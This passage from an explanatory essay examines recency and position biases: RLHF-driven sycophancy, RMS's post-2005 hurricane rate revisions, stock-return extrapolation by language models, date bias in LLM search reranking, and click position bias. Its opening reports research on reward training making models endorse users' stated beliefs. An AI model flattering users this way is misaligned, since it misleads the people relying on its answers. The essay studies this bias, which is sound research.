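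The human raters who judge answers during post-training are a second possible source. Developers often use their ratings to train a reward model, a program that predicts which answers people will prefer, and then adjust the language model to earn higher predicted rewards. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse how this can increase sycophancy, in this case the tendency to endorse a belief that the user has expressed. The direction of the change depends on the covariance, among the original model's answers, between endorsing the belief (*A*) and the reward (*r*). For a property that an answer either has or lacks, the covariance is

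$$\text{Cov}(A, r) = P(A)\,[1 - P(A)]\,(\bar{r}_{A} - \bar{r}_{\text{not }A})$$

*P(A)* is the share of answers that endorse the belief, and the last bracket is the difference in average reward between those answers and the rest. If answers that agree with the user receive higher rewards on average, training makes them more common. Shapira and colleagues found that such reward gaps were common in their experiments. The same reasoning would apply to hopeful forecasts if raters preferred them, but none of these studies measured whether they do.

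Cho and Koshiyama suggest a third possible explanation, as a hypothesis: the developers had different aims. They point out that Alibaba's training rewarded truthfulness and robustness, while Meta's put more weight on helpfulness, which other research has linked to overconfident answers. This fits the opposite shifts in the two model families better than a bias common to all human raters would, but the companies may also have used different raters or given them different instructions.

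Models also don't seem to simply reproduce average human opinion. *Analyzing and Correcting Benevolence Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 18 models' answers with people's answers to large social surveys. On average, the models gave kinder answers than people did, including slightly more optimistic ones about fairness. The difference was larger in bigger models and smaller when a model reasoned before answering. Either the models amplified a human tendency or post-training added one, but the comparison doesn't show which.

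Cross-tuning, which gives the same post-training to different base models, can help separate the effects of pretraining from those of post-training. Distinguishing the effects of the raters' preferences from those of the developer's aims would take another experiment, in which different raters follow the same instructions. Both experiments would need questions about success and about failure, on events with known outcomes, to show whether the training had changed the model's optimism or only its tendency to say "yes".

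## Hurricane risk models rewritten after 2005

Hurricane risk models are easier to inspect than language models. If a language model's forecasts are too high, the cause lies somewhere in its training, which few outsiders can examine, whereas people choose how many storms a hurricane model assumes. In 2006, after two disastrous hurricane seasons, the Californian company Risk Management Solutions (RMS) raised that number. As with the filters in hiring software, it is easy to see how human judgement entered the model, but harder to tell whether that judgement was biased.

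### How a catastrophe model works

A catastrophe model is software that simulates disasters and estimates what they would cost insurers, who use the results to set prices and decide how much money to hold. Lonfat, Boissonnade and Muir-Wood (2007), who worked at RMS, describe the model's four parts in *Atlantic basin, U.S. and Caribbean landfall activity rates over the 2006–2010 period*. The first is a large set of simulated storms, each with a track, a strength and a probability. The second calculates the wind speed at each place a storm crosses, the third converts wind into damage, and the fourth calculates how much of the damage insurers must pay for under their contracts. RMS's set of simulated storms contains over 500,000 hurricanes, according to *Estimating rates of land falling US hurricanes on a 5-year timescale* by Coughlin, Turner and colleagues.

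Staff, rather than machine learning, set the probabilities so that the simulated storms add up to a chosen number of landfalls (hurricanes reaching the coast) per year. Doubling every probability would double the average annual loss without changing the simulated winds or buildings. Until 2005, RMS used the average since 1900, which was about 1.7 US landfalls a year, including 0.66 by major hurricanes (those with winds of at least 111 mph).

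### Four scientists in Bermuda

The hurricanes of 2004 and 2005 cost insurers more than $80 billion, according to Clark (2009), who founded RMS's competitor AIR Worldwide. The Atlantic had been unusually active since 1995, and RMS decided that the average since 1900 was no longer a good guide to the next few years. In October 2005, about six weeks after Hurricane Katrina, RMS brought four hurricane scientists together in Bermuda and asked them what to expect from 2006 to 2010. RMS's research chief told Institutional Investor, in *RMS estimates 40% increase in modelled hurricane losses*, that the new view would have been "less credible if we said it on our own".

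For the Atlantic as a whole, the scientists agreed to give 90% of the weight to the average for 1995–2005 and 10% to the average since 1950. This produced a forecast of 3.9 major hurricanes a year, compared with 2.7 for the longer period. For the US coast, each scientist estimated the chance that annual landfalls would exceed various levels, such as the long-run average and the average since 1995. RMS turned the answers into expected rates and averaged them, which gave 2.1 landfalls a year, 0.9 of them major. As a check, it multiplied the 3.9 major Atlantic hurricanes by 27%, the average share that had reached the US coast at that strength since 1950, and got about 1 major landfall a year.

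Accounts of the meeting differ. Lonfat and colleagues describe a structured exercise in which the RMS mediator only introduced and clarified the questions, and nobody told the scientists how the rates would affect modelled losses. They report that the four estimates for major hurricanes differed by less than 5%. St. John's (2010) investigation for the Sarasota Herald-Tribune, *Florida insurers rely on dubious storm model*, describes a hurried meeting and four estimates that were all above average but otherwise had little in common. "We were just winging it," said Jim Elsner, one of the scientists. An RMS spokeswoman told The Royal Gazette she understood that Elsner felt the Herald-Tribune had exaggerated his concerns. Both accounts agree that the meeting ran out of time to discuss which parts of the coast the storms would hit, so RMS staff settled that later.

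### From a rate to a premium

The modeled rate of major hurricane landfalls rose by about 35%. RMS calculated that average annual losses would be 40% higher in Florida, in the Southeast and along the Gulf Coast, and 25% to 30% higher in areas further north (Insurance Journal, *Modeler RMS Reaffirms Hurricane Loss Projections Through 2011*, 2006). The increase was generally 15% to 25% for the very large losses that insurers expect once in 50 to 100 years.

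These figures affected prices before the software was finished. In December 2005, A.M. Best, which rates the financial strength of insurers, decided to test insurers against the new model. By St. John's account, the industry needed another $82 billion to pass. Reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers, were using the new numbers by January 2006. State Farm raised its estimate of potential hurricane losses by $1.5 billion and bought more reinsurance, which led to a 47% rate increase for its Florida customers. Allstate raised its loss estimates by 41% and asked for a 22% rate increase.

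Premiums rose partly because of the model, but also because eight hurricanes had hit Florida in two years and some reinsurers deliberately held back cover to get a better price. Another of St. John's articles, reprinted in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Sarasota Herald-Tribune, by Paige St. John* (2011), reports that the average price of reinsurance in Florida doubled and the average home premium rose by 80%. These figures don't separate the model's effect from that of the other causes.

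Florida requires a state commission to approve a model before insurers can use it to justify home insurance rates. RMS withdrew the five-year version in May 2007, after reviewers concluded that it fell short of some standards (Claims Journal, 2007). RMS continued to recommend that version for managing risk and the long-run version for Florida's regulators, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Fla OKs EQECAT AIR delays RMS 6.0 model* (2007). But the five-year forecast could still affect homeowners indirectly, through the price their insurers paid for reinsurance.

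### How much weight the recent years deserve

An invented example shows how much depends on the weight. Suppose a stretch of coast has averaged 0.6 landfalls a year for a century and then has four in two years, a rate of 2. If *w* is the weight on the recent years, the new rate is

$$\text{rate} = w \times 2 + (1 - w) \times 0.6$$

| Weight on the recent years | Landfalls per year | Landfalls expected in five years |
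|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.60 | 3.0 |
| 25% | 0.95 | 4.8 |
| 50% | 1.30 | 6.5 |
| 75% | 1.65 | 8.3 |
| 90% | 1.86 | 9.3 |
| 100% | 2.00 | 10.0 |

One can interpret the weight as the probability that the rate has risen to 2 rather than stayed at 0.6. Someone who chooses 90% is acting as if they were 90% sure of the change. Yet if landfalls occur at random at the old rate, any given pair of years has about a 3% chance of four or more landfalls, so a century should contain about three such pairs. A modeller who raised the rate after each pair would overreact every time.

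RMS's panel had eleven recent years to go on, which is much better than two but still not many. Jewson, Penzer and Casey, in *Year ahead prediction of US landfalling hurricane numbers*, worked out the best weight for such a case. (Jewson worked for RMS but did this research privately.) They assumed that the rate really had jumped in 1995 and would stay high. Even then, the recent average is a poor guide by itself, because chance affects it so much. The earlier average is too low but much steadier, so a mixture has a smaller expected squared error than either. The best weight on the recent average is

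$$w = \frac{(\lambda_1-\lambda_2)^2 + \lambda_2/n_2}{(\lambda_1-\lambda_2)^2 + \lambda_2/n_2 + \lambda_1/n_1}$$

where *n<sub>1</sub>* and *n<sub>2</sub>* are the numbers of recent and earlier years (11 and 95), and *λ<sub>1</sub>* and *λ<sub>2</sub>* are the average landfalls per year in each period. The weight increases with the gap between the two rates and with the amount of recent data.

For all hurricanes, the formula gives the recent average a weight of 66% and forecasts 2.06 landfalls a year, almost the same as the panel's 2.1. For major hurricanes, of which only ten had made landfall since 1995, the weight is 52% and the forecast is 0.77. The panel's figure was 0.9, close to the recent average of 0.91, and the formula would need a weight of about 97% to match it. By this standard, about half of the panel's increase for major hurricanes was excessive. *United States hurricane landfalls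 and damages* (Pielke, 2009) reports that major hurricanes have caused about 85% of all US hurricane damage, which makes them the most important storms for insurers.

The panel could reply that about 45 major hurricanes had formed in the Atlantic from 1995 to 2005, a far larger sample than ten landfalls, and that their number had clearly risen. If a constant share of them reaches the coast, landfalls should rise too. But that share varies a lot. It was only about 10% from 1995 to 2003, then rose sharply in 2004 and 2005. Pielke points out that the increase in storms was in the far east of the Atlantic, away from land. He also found that a perfect forecast of the number of Atlantic storms from 2000 to 2008, combined with a constant share, would have predicted landfalls better than the long-run average in only five of the nine years.

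### The five years that followed

From 2006 to 2010, four hurricanes hit the United States and none hit Florida. PropertyCasualty360 (2011) reports Clark's comparison of the insured losses with RMS's projection. The other forecasts below are the annual rates multiplied by five:

| 2006–2010 | Long-run average | RMS forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| US landfalls | 8.5 | 10.5 | 4 |
| Major landfalls | 3.3 | 4.5 | 0 |
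| Insured losses | about $50 billion | $67 billion | $15 billion |

The long-run average was also much too high, though less so than RMS's forecast. In a second report by PropertyCasualty360 (2011), RMS replied that its rate was an average over many possible five-year periods, not a prediction for any one of them.

A short calculation supports RMS on this point. If landfalls occur independently, a rate of 2.1 a year produces four or fewer in five years about 2% of the time, and a rate of 1.7 does so about 7% of the time. Exactly four landfalls are about three times as likely at the lower rate, so the result is only weak evidence against the RMS forecast. It would take almost 50 years of data for the gap between the two rates to be twice the typical chance error in the average. Pielke likewise concludes that it will be decades before anyone can demonstrate skill at such forecasts.

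A competing modelling firm, EQECAT, objected that the result depends on when the count starts. Annual losses averaged about $3 billion from 2006 to 2010 but about $15 billion from 2004 to 2010. However, the losses of 2004 and 2005 prompted the new forecasts, so they can't serve as an independent test of those forecasts.

### From a panel to a formula

RMS kept its forecast almost unchanged after consulting seven scientists in 2006. In 2008 it asked another seven to each divide 30 tiddlywinks among 39 statistical models, based on how much they trusted each model. The combined result lowered the rate for major landfalls from 0.9 to 0.8. St. John reports that RMS did not tell clients about the lower rate until April 2009, and a broker said that many clients disregarded it, although they had quickly adopted the earlier increase. This selective use looks more like self-interest than a bias towards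 recent events.

Pielke, who was on the 2008 panel, later ranked the 39 models with a random number generator and got nearly the same forecast as the panel. The scientists' opinions had therefore made little difference to the result, which depended mostly on which models RMS had put on the list. Pielke thought these leaned towards high forecasts.

By late 2010 RMS had removed the panel from its method. RMS (2017) describes a method that combines 13 statistical models, each weighted by how well it would have predicted past periods. Some of the models look for shifts between busy and quiet phases, and others rely on sea temperatures. After several quiet years, the forecast for 2017–2021 was the first to fall below the long-run rate, by 1% for all hurricanes and 6% for major ones. The 2017 season was one of the busiest and costliest on record.

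RMS could test the method on hypothetical seasons because it was now an explicit rule, unlike a language model's learned preference for recent data. RMS (2018) found that a 2018 season with few major hurricanes and no major US landfall would leave the forecast below average. A single major landfall would cancel the shift to a quiet phase and put the forecast slightly above average, though the rate might change little because the forecast was already close to average.

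*North Atlantic Hurricane Version 21* (Waters, 2021) reports that the forecast for 2021–2025 rose in every Atlantic region after the record number of storms in 2020. The company, now part of Moody's, updated both its long-run and five-year rates again in May 2025 (Neal, *Discover what's coming up in Version 25*). No hurricane hit the continental United States that year (Pielke, 2025, *US Hurricanes 2025 in Review*).

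### An overreaction or a sound response

A forecast that goes up after busy years and down after quiet ones isn't necessarily biased, because some response is right if the true rate changes, and there is evidence that it does. In *Year-ahead prediction of US landfalling hurricane numbers*, Khare and Jewson predicted each year's landfalls from the average of the years before it. Averages over the previous 6 to 28 years, depending on where they started the data, did better than longer ones. When they shuffled the years at random, such short averages rarely did best, so the advantage was probably not luck.

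RMS also had a physical reason to expect more storms. Hurricanes draw energy from warm water, and the tropical Atlantic had warmed. The four scientists expected the high activity to last at least another 10 to 15 years. Earlier warm periods may show whether the higher rate was a response to the ocean or to recent disasters. If the warm ocean was the reason, those periods should support a higher rate too.

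The physical argument justifies raising loss estimates, but perhaps by much less than RMS did. When Lonfat and colleagues combined 1995–2005 with an earlier active phase, from 1926 to 1969, they got averages of 2.1 landfalls a year and 0.83 major ones, close to the panel's figures. But AIR based a model on warm-water years since 1900 and estimated that losses across the country would be 16% above the long-run level, compared with 40% for RMS.

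The timing also gives some reason to suspect that RMS was reacting to recent disasters. Atlantic hurricanes had been frequent for a decade before RMS changed its rate, but it made the change only when the storms began to hit the coast. However, St. John reports that insurers were already asking for a shorter outlook before Katrina, so Katrina may only have sped up a change that was coming anyway.

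A better test would use many forecasts. If the method gives recent years too much weight, there will tend to be fewer landfalls than predicted after high forecasts and more after low ones. The errors would not have this pattern if the method weighted recent years correctly. The high forecast for 2006–2010 was too high, and the low one for 2017–2021 came just before a very destructive season, which is consistent with overreaction. But these are only two forecasts, and each decade adds only two more five-year forecasts that don't overlap.

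## Language models that give recent events too much weight

RMS chose how much weight its hurricane forecast gave to recent years, but nobody chooses this for a language model. Researchers can instead estimate the weight from the model's answers. The clearest evidence comes from forecasts of stock returns, because people have a well-documented habit of expecting recent returns to continue.

### How investors extrapolate

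*Expectations of Returns and Expected Returns* (Greenwood and Shleifer, 2014) compared six sources of data on what investors expected from the stock market between 1963 and 2011. The sources largely agreed. Investors expected high returns when past returns had been high, but economists' models tended to predict low returns at those times.

NBER's *The Return of Survey Expectations* describes the pattern in one of these sources, a Gallup survey. On a chart, investors' expectations practically coincide with the previous year's return. But the correlation between their expectations and the following year's return is slightly negative and not clearly different from zero, so the previous year's return was little or no help in predicting the next year's.

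Economists call this habit return extrapolation. Da, Huang and Jin (2021), in *Extrapolative Beliefs in the Cross Section*, found it for individual stocks too, using data from Forcerank, a website where people ranked ten stocks by expected performance over the next week.

### Measuring the weight on each past period

Forecasters rarely state how much weight they give to each past return, but a regression can recover the weights from enough forecasts. Suppose a forecaster sees two months of returns for many stocks, and the answers average out as follows:

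| Return two months ago | Return last month | Forecast for next month | Average return that followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 0% | 10% | 5.0% | 0.5% |
| 10% | 0% | 2.0% | 0.8% |

An extra 10 points last month raised the forecast by 4 points, so the weight on last month is 0.4. The same gain a month earlier raised it by 1 point, a weight of 0.1. The regression finds the weights that best fit all the forecasts at once:

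$$\text{forecast} = a + b_0\, r_{\text{last month}} + b_1\, r_{\text{two months ago}}$$

Running the same regression on the returns that followed gives weights of −0.05 and −0.02. The data justify these weights, and the bias is the difference between the two sets of weights. A weight of 0.4 would be correct in a market where 40% of each month's gain carried over into the next.

### GPT-4o's rankings in 2024

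Chen, Green and colleagues (2024), in *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, entered a language model in almost 1,300 past Forcerank contests. They gave GPT-4o the last twelve weekly returns of each contest's ten stocks, without names or dates, and asked it to rank the stocks by their return in the following week. They then ran regressions on the model's rankings, the people's rankings and the actual results. When they expressed past returns as ranks too, the weights were:

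| Week | Weight in people's rankings | Weight in GPT-4o's rankings | Weight the results justify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest | 0.30 | 0.91 | −0.02 |
| Two weeks ago | 0.04 | 0.07 | −0.01 |
| Three weeks ago | 0.05 | 0.02 | −0.02 |
| Four weeks ago | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Each of the eight weeks before | 0.01 to 0.04 | 0.01 to 0.02 | −0.01 to 0.03 |

GPT-4o's forecast nearly copied the previous week's ranking, which had almost no predictive value. People's forecasts also followed that ranking, but less closely. The comparison slightly favors people, because they could also use news and their knowledge of the companies, while GPT-4o had only the returns.

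The contest also forced the model to rank ten stocks, even if it expected hardly any difference between them. A forecaster who thought last week's winners would do better by a hundredth of a percentage point would produce the same ranking as one who expected them to do far better. As with the network that had to label every array of faces happy or sad, a forced choice can make a slight tendency look very strong. The rankings show that GPT-4o favoured recent winners without good reason, but not how much it expected them to gain.

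In a separate test, Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4o up to ten years of a stock's monthly returns and asked it to forecast the next month's return as a percentage. They used 10,000 combinations of a stock and a month between 1926 and 2023. The forecasts averaged 2.2%, while the actual returns averaged 1.15%. The forecasts were also well above the 1.4% average of the returns in the prompt, so unusually poor months in the sample probably don't fully explain the gap. Fewer than 1 in 200 forecasts were negative. A habit of saying "yes" can't explain this optimism, because the model answered with a number.

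GPT-4o was much better at judging uncertainty. It gave ranges meant to contain the actual return 80% of the time, and they did so about 77% of the time. In an earlier survey, company finance chiefs' 80% ranges contained the actual return only 36% of the time. However, the finance chiefs were forecasting the whole market, and GPT-4o was given years of data. A range from the 10th to the 90th percentile of that data would have contained 79% of the outcomes, slightly more than the model's ranges did.

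### Whether newer models do better

Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, report better results for some models, although the models they tested date from 2023 and 2024. They showed each model a chart of 40 values from a random series and asked for the next ones. Each value depended on the one before:

$$x_t = \mu + \rho\, x_{t-1} + \epsilon_t$$

Here *μ* is a constant (zero in these tests), *ε<sub>t</sub>* is random noise, and *ρ* is the persistence, the share of each value that carries over to the next. The best forecast is the long-run average if *ρ* is 0 and the latest value if *ρ* is 1. Bini and colleagues calculated the persistence that the models' forecasts implied and compared it with the true figure.

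For forecasts one step ahead, the larger models (GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro) came close to the series' true persistence. The smaller models (GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash) overestimated it, as people do, especially when it was low. But the larger models made the same error when forecasting five steps ahead. They also made it one step ahead when the researchers told them more about how the series worked, although such information makes no difference to people.

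*Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) reports that models forecasting customer demand overreacted to the latest figures when demand was stable, but less than people did.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning*, found strong extrapolation in a newer model, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B. They gave the model twelve months of returns for companies in the S&P 500 index and asked for next month's return as a number, which avoids the problem with rankings. Across about 52,000 forecasts for 2016 to 2024, the model gave the latest month a weight of 0.39 and the month before a weight of 0.11. The weights that fit the actual returns were −0.05 and −0.02, so Qwen's forecasts were much like those in the invented example.

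Telling the model that it was a sophisticated rational investor raised the weight on the latest month slightly, to 0.43. An explicit warning about extrapolation lowered the weight to 0.23. Gao and colleagues then trained the model further on actual returns from 2001 to 2011, which lowered the weight to −0.12. They describe this as correcting the bias, but the new weight is more than twice as negative as the later data justify. The retrained model also became too optimistic. Its forecasts averaged 2.9% a month, while the original model's forecasts and the actual returns both averaged 1.1%.

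In the most recent test, Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026, *Can Language Models Learn to Forecast Stock Prices?*) let GPT-5.6, Claude Fable 5 and GLM-5.3 look up prices and news before forecasting a stock's return. The models predicted a gain in about 70% of cases, and a gain occurred in 51%. Because stocks rise on average, a forecaster with no useful information should predict a small gain every time, so the 70% figure does not by itself show the optimism that Guo and colleagues infer from it. The forecasts were also typically less than half the size of the actual moves. Good forecasts should be smaller than the moves, since most of a stock's movement is unpredictable, so this is not necessarily the weakness the paper considers it to be.

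Guo and colleagues didn't report how much weight the models gave to each past return, so their study can't show whether the latest models extrapolate less than earlier ones. The older evidence suggests that larger models extrapolate less in simple, short-range tasks. The bias was still strong in at least one widely used model from 2025, Qwen3-32B.

### False dates on search results

Language models can also favour recent information when they judge text. Some search systems first collect passages that match the user's words, then use a language model to reorder them by relevance. *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?* (Fang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a publication date affects the reordering.

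Fang and colleagues used 129 search queries from two standard test collections. For each query, a model ranked 100 passages. They then added a false date to the start of every passage. The passage in last place got 1 January 2025, the one above it got the same day in 2024, and so on up to the first, which got 1926. The model then ranked the passages again. Only the dates had changed, so if they didn't matter, the order should have stayed much the same.

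In a second experiment, Fang and colleagues asked four of the models to choose the more relevant of two passages, which human judges had rated equally relevant. They then dated the chosen passage 1980 and the other 2025, and asked again.

| Model | Top ten became newer by (2021 collection) | Top ten became newer by (2022 collection) | Choices reversed in pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 3.9 years | 4.8 years | 25% |
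| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3.2 years | 3.0 years | Not tested |
| Llama 3 70B | 2.8 years | 2.2 years | 21% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.0 years | 2.8 years | 12% |
| GPT-4 | 1.3 years | 1.9 years | Not tested |
| GPT-4o | 1.3 years | 1.4 years | Not tested |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.8 years | 1.5 years | 9% |

Larger models were generally less affected than smaller ones from the same company, although Llama 3 70B reversed its choice more often than Llama 3 8B when both passages were highly relevant. One passage moved 95 places. The average shifts were small by comparison, since replacing the top ten passages with the bottom ten would have made the top ten 90 years newer.

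Even these shifts may be partly unrelated to dates. The top ten passages had the ten oldest dates, so replacing any of them with a passage from lower in the list made the top ten newer on average. A model that reshuffled the list at random would therefore seem to prefer recent text. Fang and colleagues also point out that the bottom of the list became older, but random reshuffling would cause that too, because the newest dates started at the bottom.

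The experiment with pairs has a similar weakness. It counted every flipped choice as a preference for the newer date, but some choices might have flipped after any change to the text. Giving both passages the same date would show how many choices flip anyway. A second control would give the newer date to the passage the model already preferred, where a real preference for recent text should make flips rarer. Without these controls, the figures in the table are better read as upper limits.

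### When newer information deserves more weight

A preference for newer text is right when the answer to a question changes over time. Suppose that a correct answer has a 10% chance of going out of date each year. After 45 years, the gap between the two dates in Fang and colleagues' pairs, the chance that it is still correct is

$$0.9^{45} \approx 0.009$$

or about 1%. For a question about who runs a company, a model should therefore strongly prefer the newer of two otherwise equal passages. If the chance of change is 1% a year, the old answer has a 64% chance of still being correct, and the preference should be much weaker. For the date of a battle, the publication date should hardly matter.

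The human judges had rated the passages without the false dates, so their ratings don't show which reversals were mistakes. A better test would sort the questions by how quickly their answers change. A model that used dates sensibly would prefer newer passages only for questions whose answers change quickly, while a biased model would prefer them for all questions.

Even when the answer to a question changes quickly, a web page's date is useful only if it shows when someone last checked the content. Fang and colleagues note that most updates to web pages are minor, such as fixing a typo, but still reset the date. Website owners can exploit this to rise in search results.

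The right weight on recent figures in a forecast also depends on how much conditions are changing, as it did for hurricane rates. In the demand forecasts, the right reaction to the latest figures was 0 when demand was stable, but people's reactions averaged 0.59, which was far too much. When demand was unstable, the right reaction was 0.94 and people averaged 0.89, which was slightly too little. The models reacted less than people in both cases, so they were closer to the right reaction when demand was stable and further from it when demand was unstable.

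Following a trend can even be right because others follow it. Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, put language models in a simulated market with six traders, where the price in each period depended on what the traders expected next:

$$p_t = \frac{\text{average forecast} + 3}{1.05}$$

In the price formula, 3 is the average dividend and 1.05 reflects 5% interest. The asset is worth 60, and if everyone forecasts 60, the price is 60. If everyone forecasts 200, the price is 193, so a trader who forecasts 60 in that market makes a large error. Some of the 15 models produced price bubbles when they traded with copies of themselves, while prices among the most advanced models settled near 60. When Saxena and colleagues placed the advanced models among trend-followers, they began to follow trends too, and some earned more by doing so. This looks like extrapolation, but it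 can be a sensible response to the other traders. It can also make prices less stable.

### Recent in time or last in the prompt

The newest figure in a series usually also comes last. Chen and colleagues described their returns as running from the oldest week to the latest, and Gao and colleagues listed the values in a separate test with artificial series in the same order. A model might give extra weight to the latest figure because it is recent, or because of where it stands in the prompt. (The effects of place in a list are the subject of *Which places in a list language models favour, and why*.)

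The weight GPT-4o gave to recent returns depended on how they were presented. When it read the weekly returns as numbers, the latest week had 13 times the weight of the week before. When it saw the same period as price charts, the ratio was only 1.3. However, past returns explained 2% of the variation in its rankings from charts, compared with 35% for numbers, so the lower ratio may only mean that it read the charts badly. Giving it 24 weeks of numbers instead of 12 also made the weights fall off more gradually, at about the same rate as people's. If the weights came from a fixed belief about how long stock trends last, they shouldn't change with the length of the table.

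Reversing the order while keeping the dates would help to separate time from place. Each return would need a label such as "March 2024", because in an undated list the order is the only clue to which figure is newest. Suppose a model gives the latest month a weight of 0.4 when it comes last, and no weight to the oldest month. With the newest month listed first and the oldest last, the possible results would be:

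| What the model favours | Weight on the newest month, now first | Weight on the oldest month, now last |
|---|---|---|
| The latest date | 0.4 | 0 |
| The last place | 0 | 0.4 |
| Both equally | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Some models may also favour the first place in a list, which would look like a preference for the latest date when the list is reversed. Shuffling the dated returns many times would avoid this, because each month would appear equally often in every place and a regression could estimate the effects of date and place separately. *Beyond Semantics* (2025) uses this kind of shuffling to study how seven open models retrieve information from a prompt, so that differences between early and late places can't come from the particular words in them.

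In Fang and colleagues' pairs, the two passages stayed in the same order when the dates changed, so a preference for the last position can't explain the reversals. Their longer lists separate the effects of date and position less well, because the newest date was always on the last passage.

### Whether the habit came from people

If the date itself matters, its influence could have several origins. Chen and colleagues, and Gao and colleagues, suggest that models learned extrapolation from the financial commentary in their training data. This is plausible, since investors do extrapolate and models are trained on what they write. Gao and colleagues add that human raters may have reinforced the habit during post-training. Neither study tested these explanations by changing the commentary or the raters.

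Chen and colleagues also asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet whether the whole market would rise or fall. The two models' answers had a correlation of 0.78, which Chen and colleagues take as a sign of the same underlying human behaviour. But both models received the same twelve monthly returns, so any two programs that weighted recent figures more heavily would have produced similar answers.

Simple copying explains the details of the bias less well. People in the Forcerank contests reacted almost twice as strongly to a loss in the latest week as to a gain, while GPT-4o reacted slightly more strongly to gains. If the model had learned the bias from investors like these, it would probably also react more strongly to losses.

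Another possible explanation is that the models are continuing a series of numbers. In most series that people write down, such as populations, temperatures or share prices, the next number is close to the last one. A model trained to predict text could learn this pattern correctly and then wrongly apply it to returns, which are barely correlated from one month to the next. The error would then come from human text that contains no bias, as may have happened when models estimated their own working times from human ones.

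The test with artificial series unrelated to finance is consistent with this. Qwen3-32B overreacted most when the latest value did not help predict future values. In that case, when a new value led it to raise its forecast by 10 points, the forecast was 4.6 points too high on average. But people make the same pattern of errors with such series, so the result doesn't show whether the model learned the habit from people.

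Researchers could test the explanations by giving a model identical numbers under different labels, such as stock returns, rainfall and the output of a random number generator. If financial commentary is the cause, the model should give the latest figure more weight when the label mentions stocks. If the model is just continuing a series, the label should make little difference.

Gao and colleagues' retraining shows that the model's design doesn't force it to extrapolate, because a model with the same design can learn to do the opposite. But training on actual returns could have removed the bias whatever its origin. To test directly whether human writing passes on the bias, researchers could train two copies of the same base model, one on commentary predicting that trends will continue and the other on commentary predicting that they will reverse. If the copies then weighted the latest return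 differently, the commentary would have to be the cause.

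## Search engines trained on what people click

Many search engines learn from clicks, and people tend to click whatever is listed first, as the NBER's subscribers did with its emailed list of papers. Researchers can measure that preference, adjust the click data for it and retrain the engine. They can't easily make a similar correction to a language model, because they would have to rewrite the financial commentary it learned from and train it again.

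### What people click when the order changes

For *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback* (2005), Joachims, Granka and colleagues tracked students' eyes as they searched with Google. In the first part of the study, 34 students chose their own queries to answer ten questions, such as where the tallest mountain in New York is. They looked at the first and second results almost equally often but clicked the first far more.

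This could simply mean that Google had put the better result first. For the second part, Joachims and colleagues recruited 22 more students and secretly altered what some of them saw. One group got Google's normal order, another got the top two results swapped, and a third got the whole page reversed. None of the students suspected anything. Judges later compared the results by how promising their summaries looked. The table combines the normal and swapped groups and counts the searches in which a student clicked only one of the top two results:

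| Judges' view of the top two results | Clicked only the first | Clicked only the second |
|---|---|---|
| First more relevant | 34 | 2 |
| Equally relevant | 20 | 4 |
| Second more relevant | 15 | 9 |

The middle row shows position bias most clearly, because the two results were equally good and students clicked the first result five times as often as the second. Even when the second result was better, they clicked the first more often. The numbers are small, and many of the clicks came from the same few students. In the swapped group alone, the split in the bottom row was only 10 to 7.

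When the results were in reverse order, the students looked at more of them, and the average position they clicked moved from 2.66 to 4.03, so they weren't following the order blindly.

Two habits seem to lead people to click the top result. They often don't look further down, and the students had looked at the second result only 57% of the time before clicking the first. The students also favoured the top result over others they had looked at, which Joachims and colleagues call trust bias.

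### How clicks become labels

A search engine scores each page on features such as how well its words match the query, and lists the pages in order of score. To learn which features matter, the program needs examples of pages labeled as relevant or irrelevant. Experts can label them, but they are expensive and have to guess what each user wanted. Clicks cost nothing, and the engine already records every query, the list it showed and what the user clicked. The simplest method labels clicked pages relevant and unclicked pages irrelevant, so the labels also reflect people's preference for the top of the list.

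The standard way to describe the problem is the position-based click model, which dates from the early research on clicks and which Ramirez Milian and Oosterhuis (2026), in *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model*, still call foundational:

$$P(\text{click}) = \theta_k \times \zeta_{q,d}$$

Here *θ<sub>k</sub>* is the chance that a user looks at position *k*, and *ζ<sub>q,d</sub>* is the chance that page *d* is relevant to a user who enters query *q*.

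Take an invented example with two items. Item A is relevant to 40% of users and stands first, where everyone sees it. Item B is relevant to 60% but stands second, where half of the users see it. In 1,000 searches, the expected clicks are

$$\text{A: } 1{,}000 \times 1 \times 0.4 = 400 \qquad\qquad \text{B: } 1{,}000 \times 0.5 \times 0.6 = 300$$

A system that doesn't correct clicks for position keeps A on top, although more people want B. *Safe, Efficient, and Robust Reinforcement Learning for Ranking and Diffusion Models* (2025) notes that an item's position can affect its clicks more than its relevance does.

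Collecting more data with the same order doesn't correct the mistake. After another 1,000 searches, A has 800 clicks and B has 600, so A's lead has doubled and the wrong order looks better supported than before. If B had started on top, it would have received 600 clicks to A's 200 in the first 1,000 searches, and the same system would have kept B there. Whichever result starts on top gets more clicks, so an accidental starting order can last indefinitely.

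The loop can also make things worse. Suppose another item gets more than 300 clicks, so the system moves B down to a place where only one user in ten looks. B now gets 60 clicks, which seems to confirm that it belonged there. The self-fulfilling prognosis after cardiac arrest works in much the same way. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) describes this loop in systems that recommend products or films, where popular items become more dominant and rarely seen items remain obscure. *Beyond Exposure* (2026) notes that the loop can also affect the income of sellers who depend on a ranking for their sales.

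### Dividing by the chance that people looked

The usual correction is inverse weighting, which divides each click by the chance that users looked at that position. In the example, A's clicks count once and B's count double:

$$\text{A: } \frac{400}{1} = 400 \qquad\qquad \text{B: } \frac{300}{0.5} = 600$$

The order reverses, and the figures now match the number of users who wanted each item. This works for any position, because dividing *θ<sub>k</sub>* × *ζ<sub>q,d</sub>* by *θ<sub>k</sub>* leaves only the relevance, *ζ<sub>q,d</sub>*.

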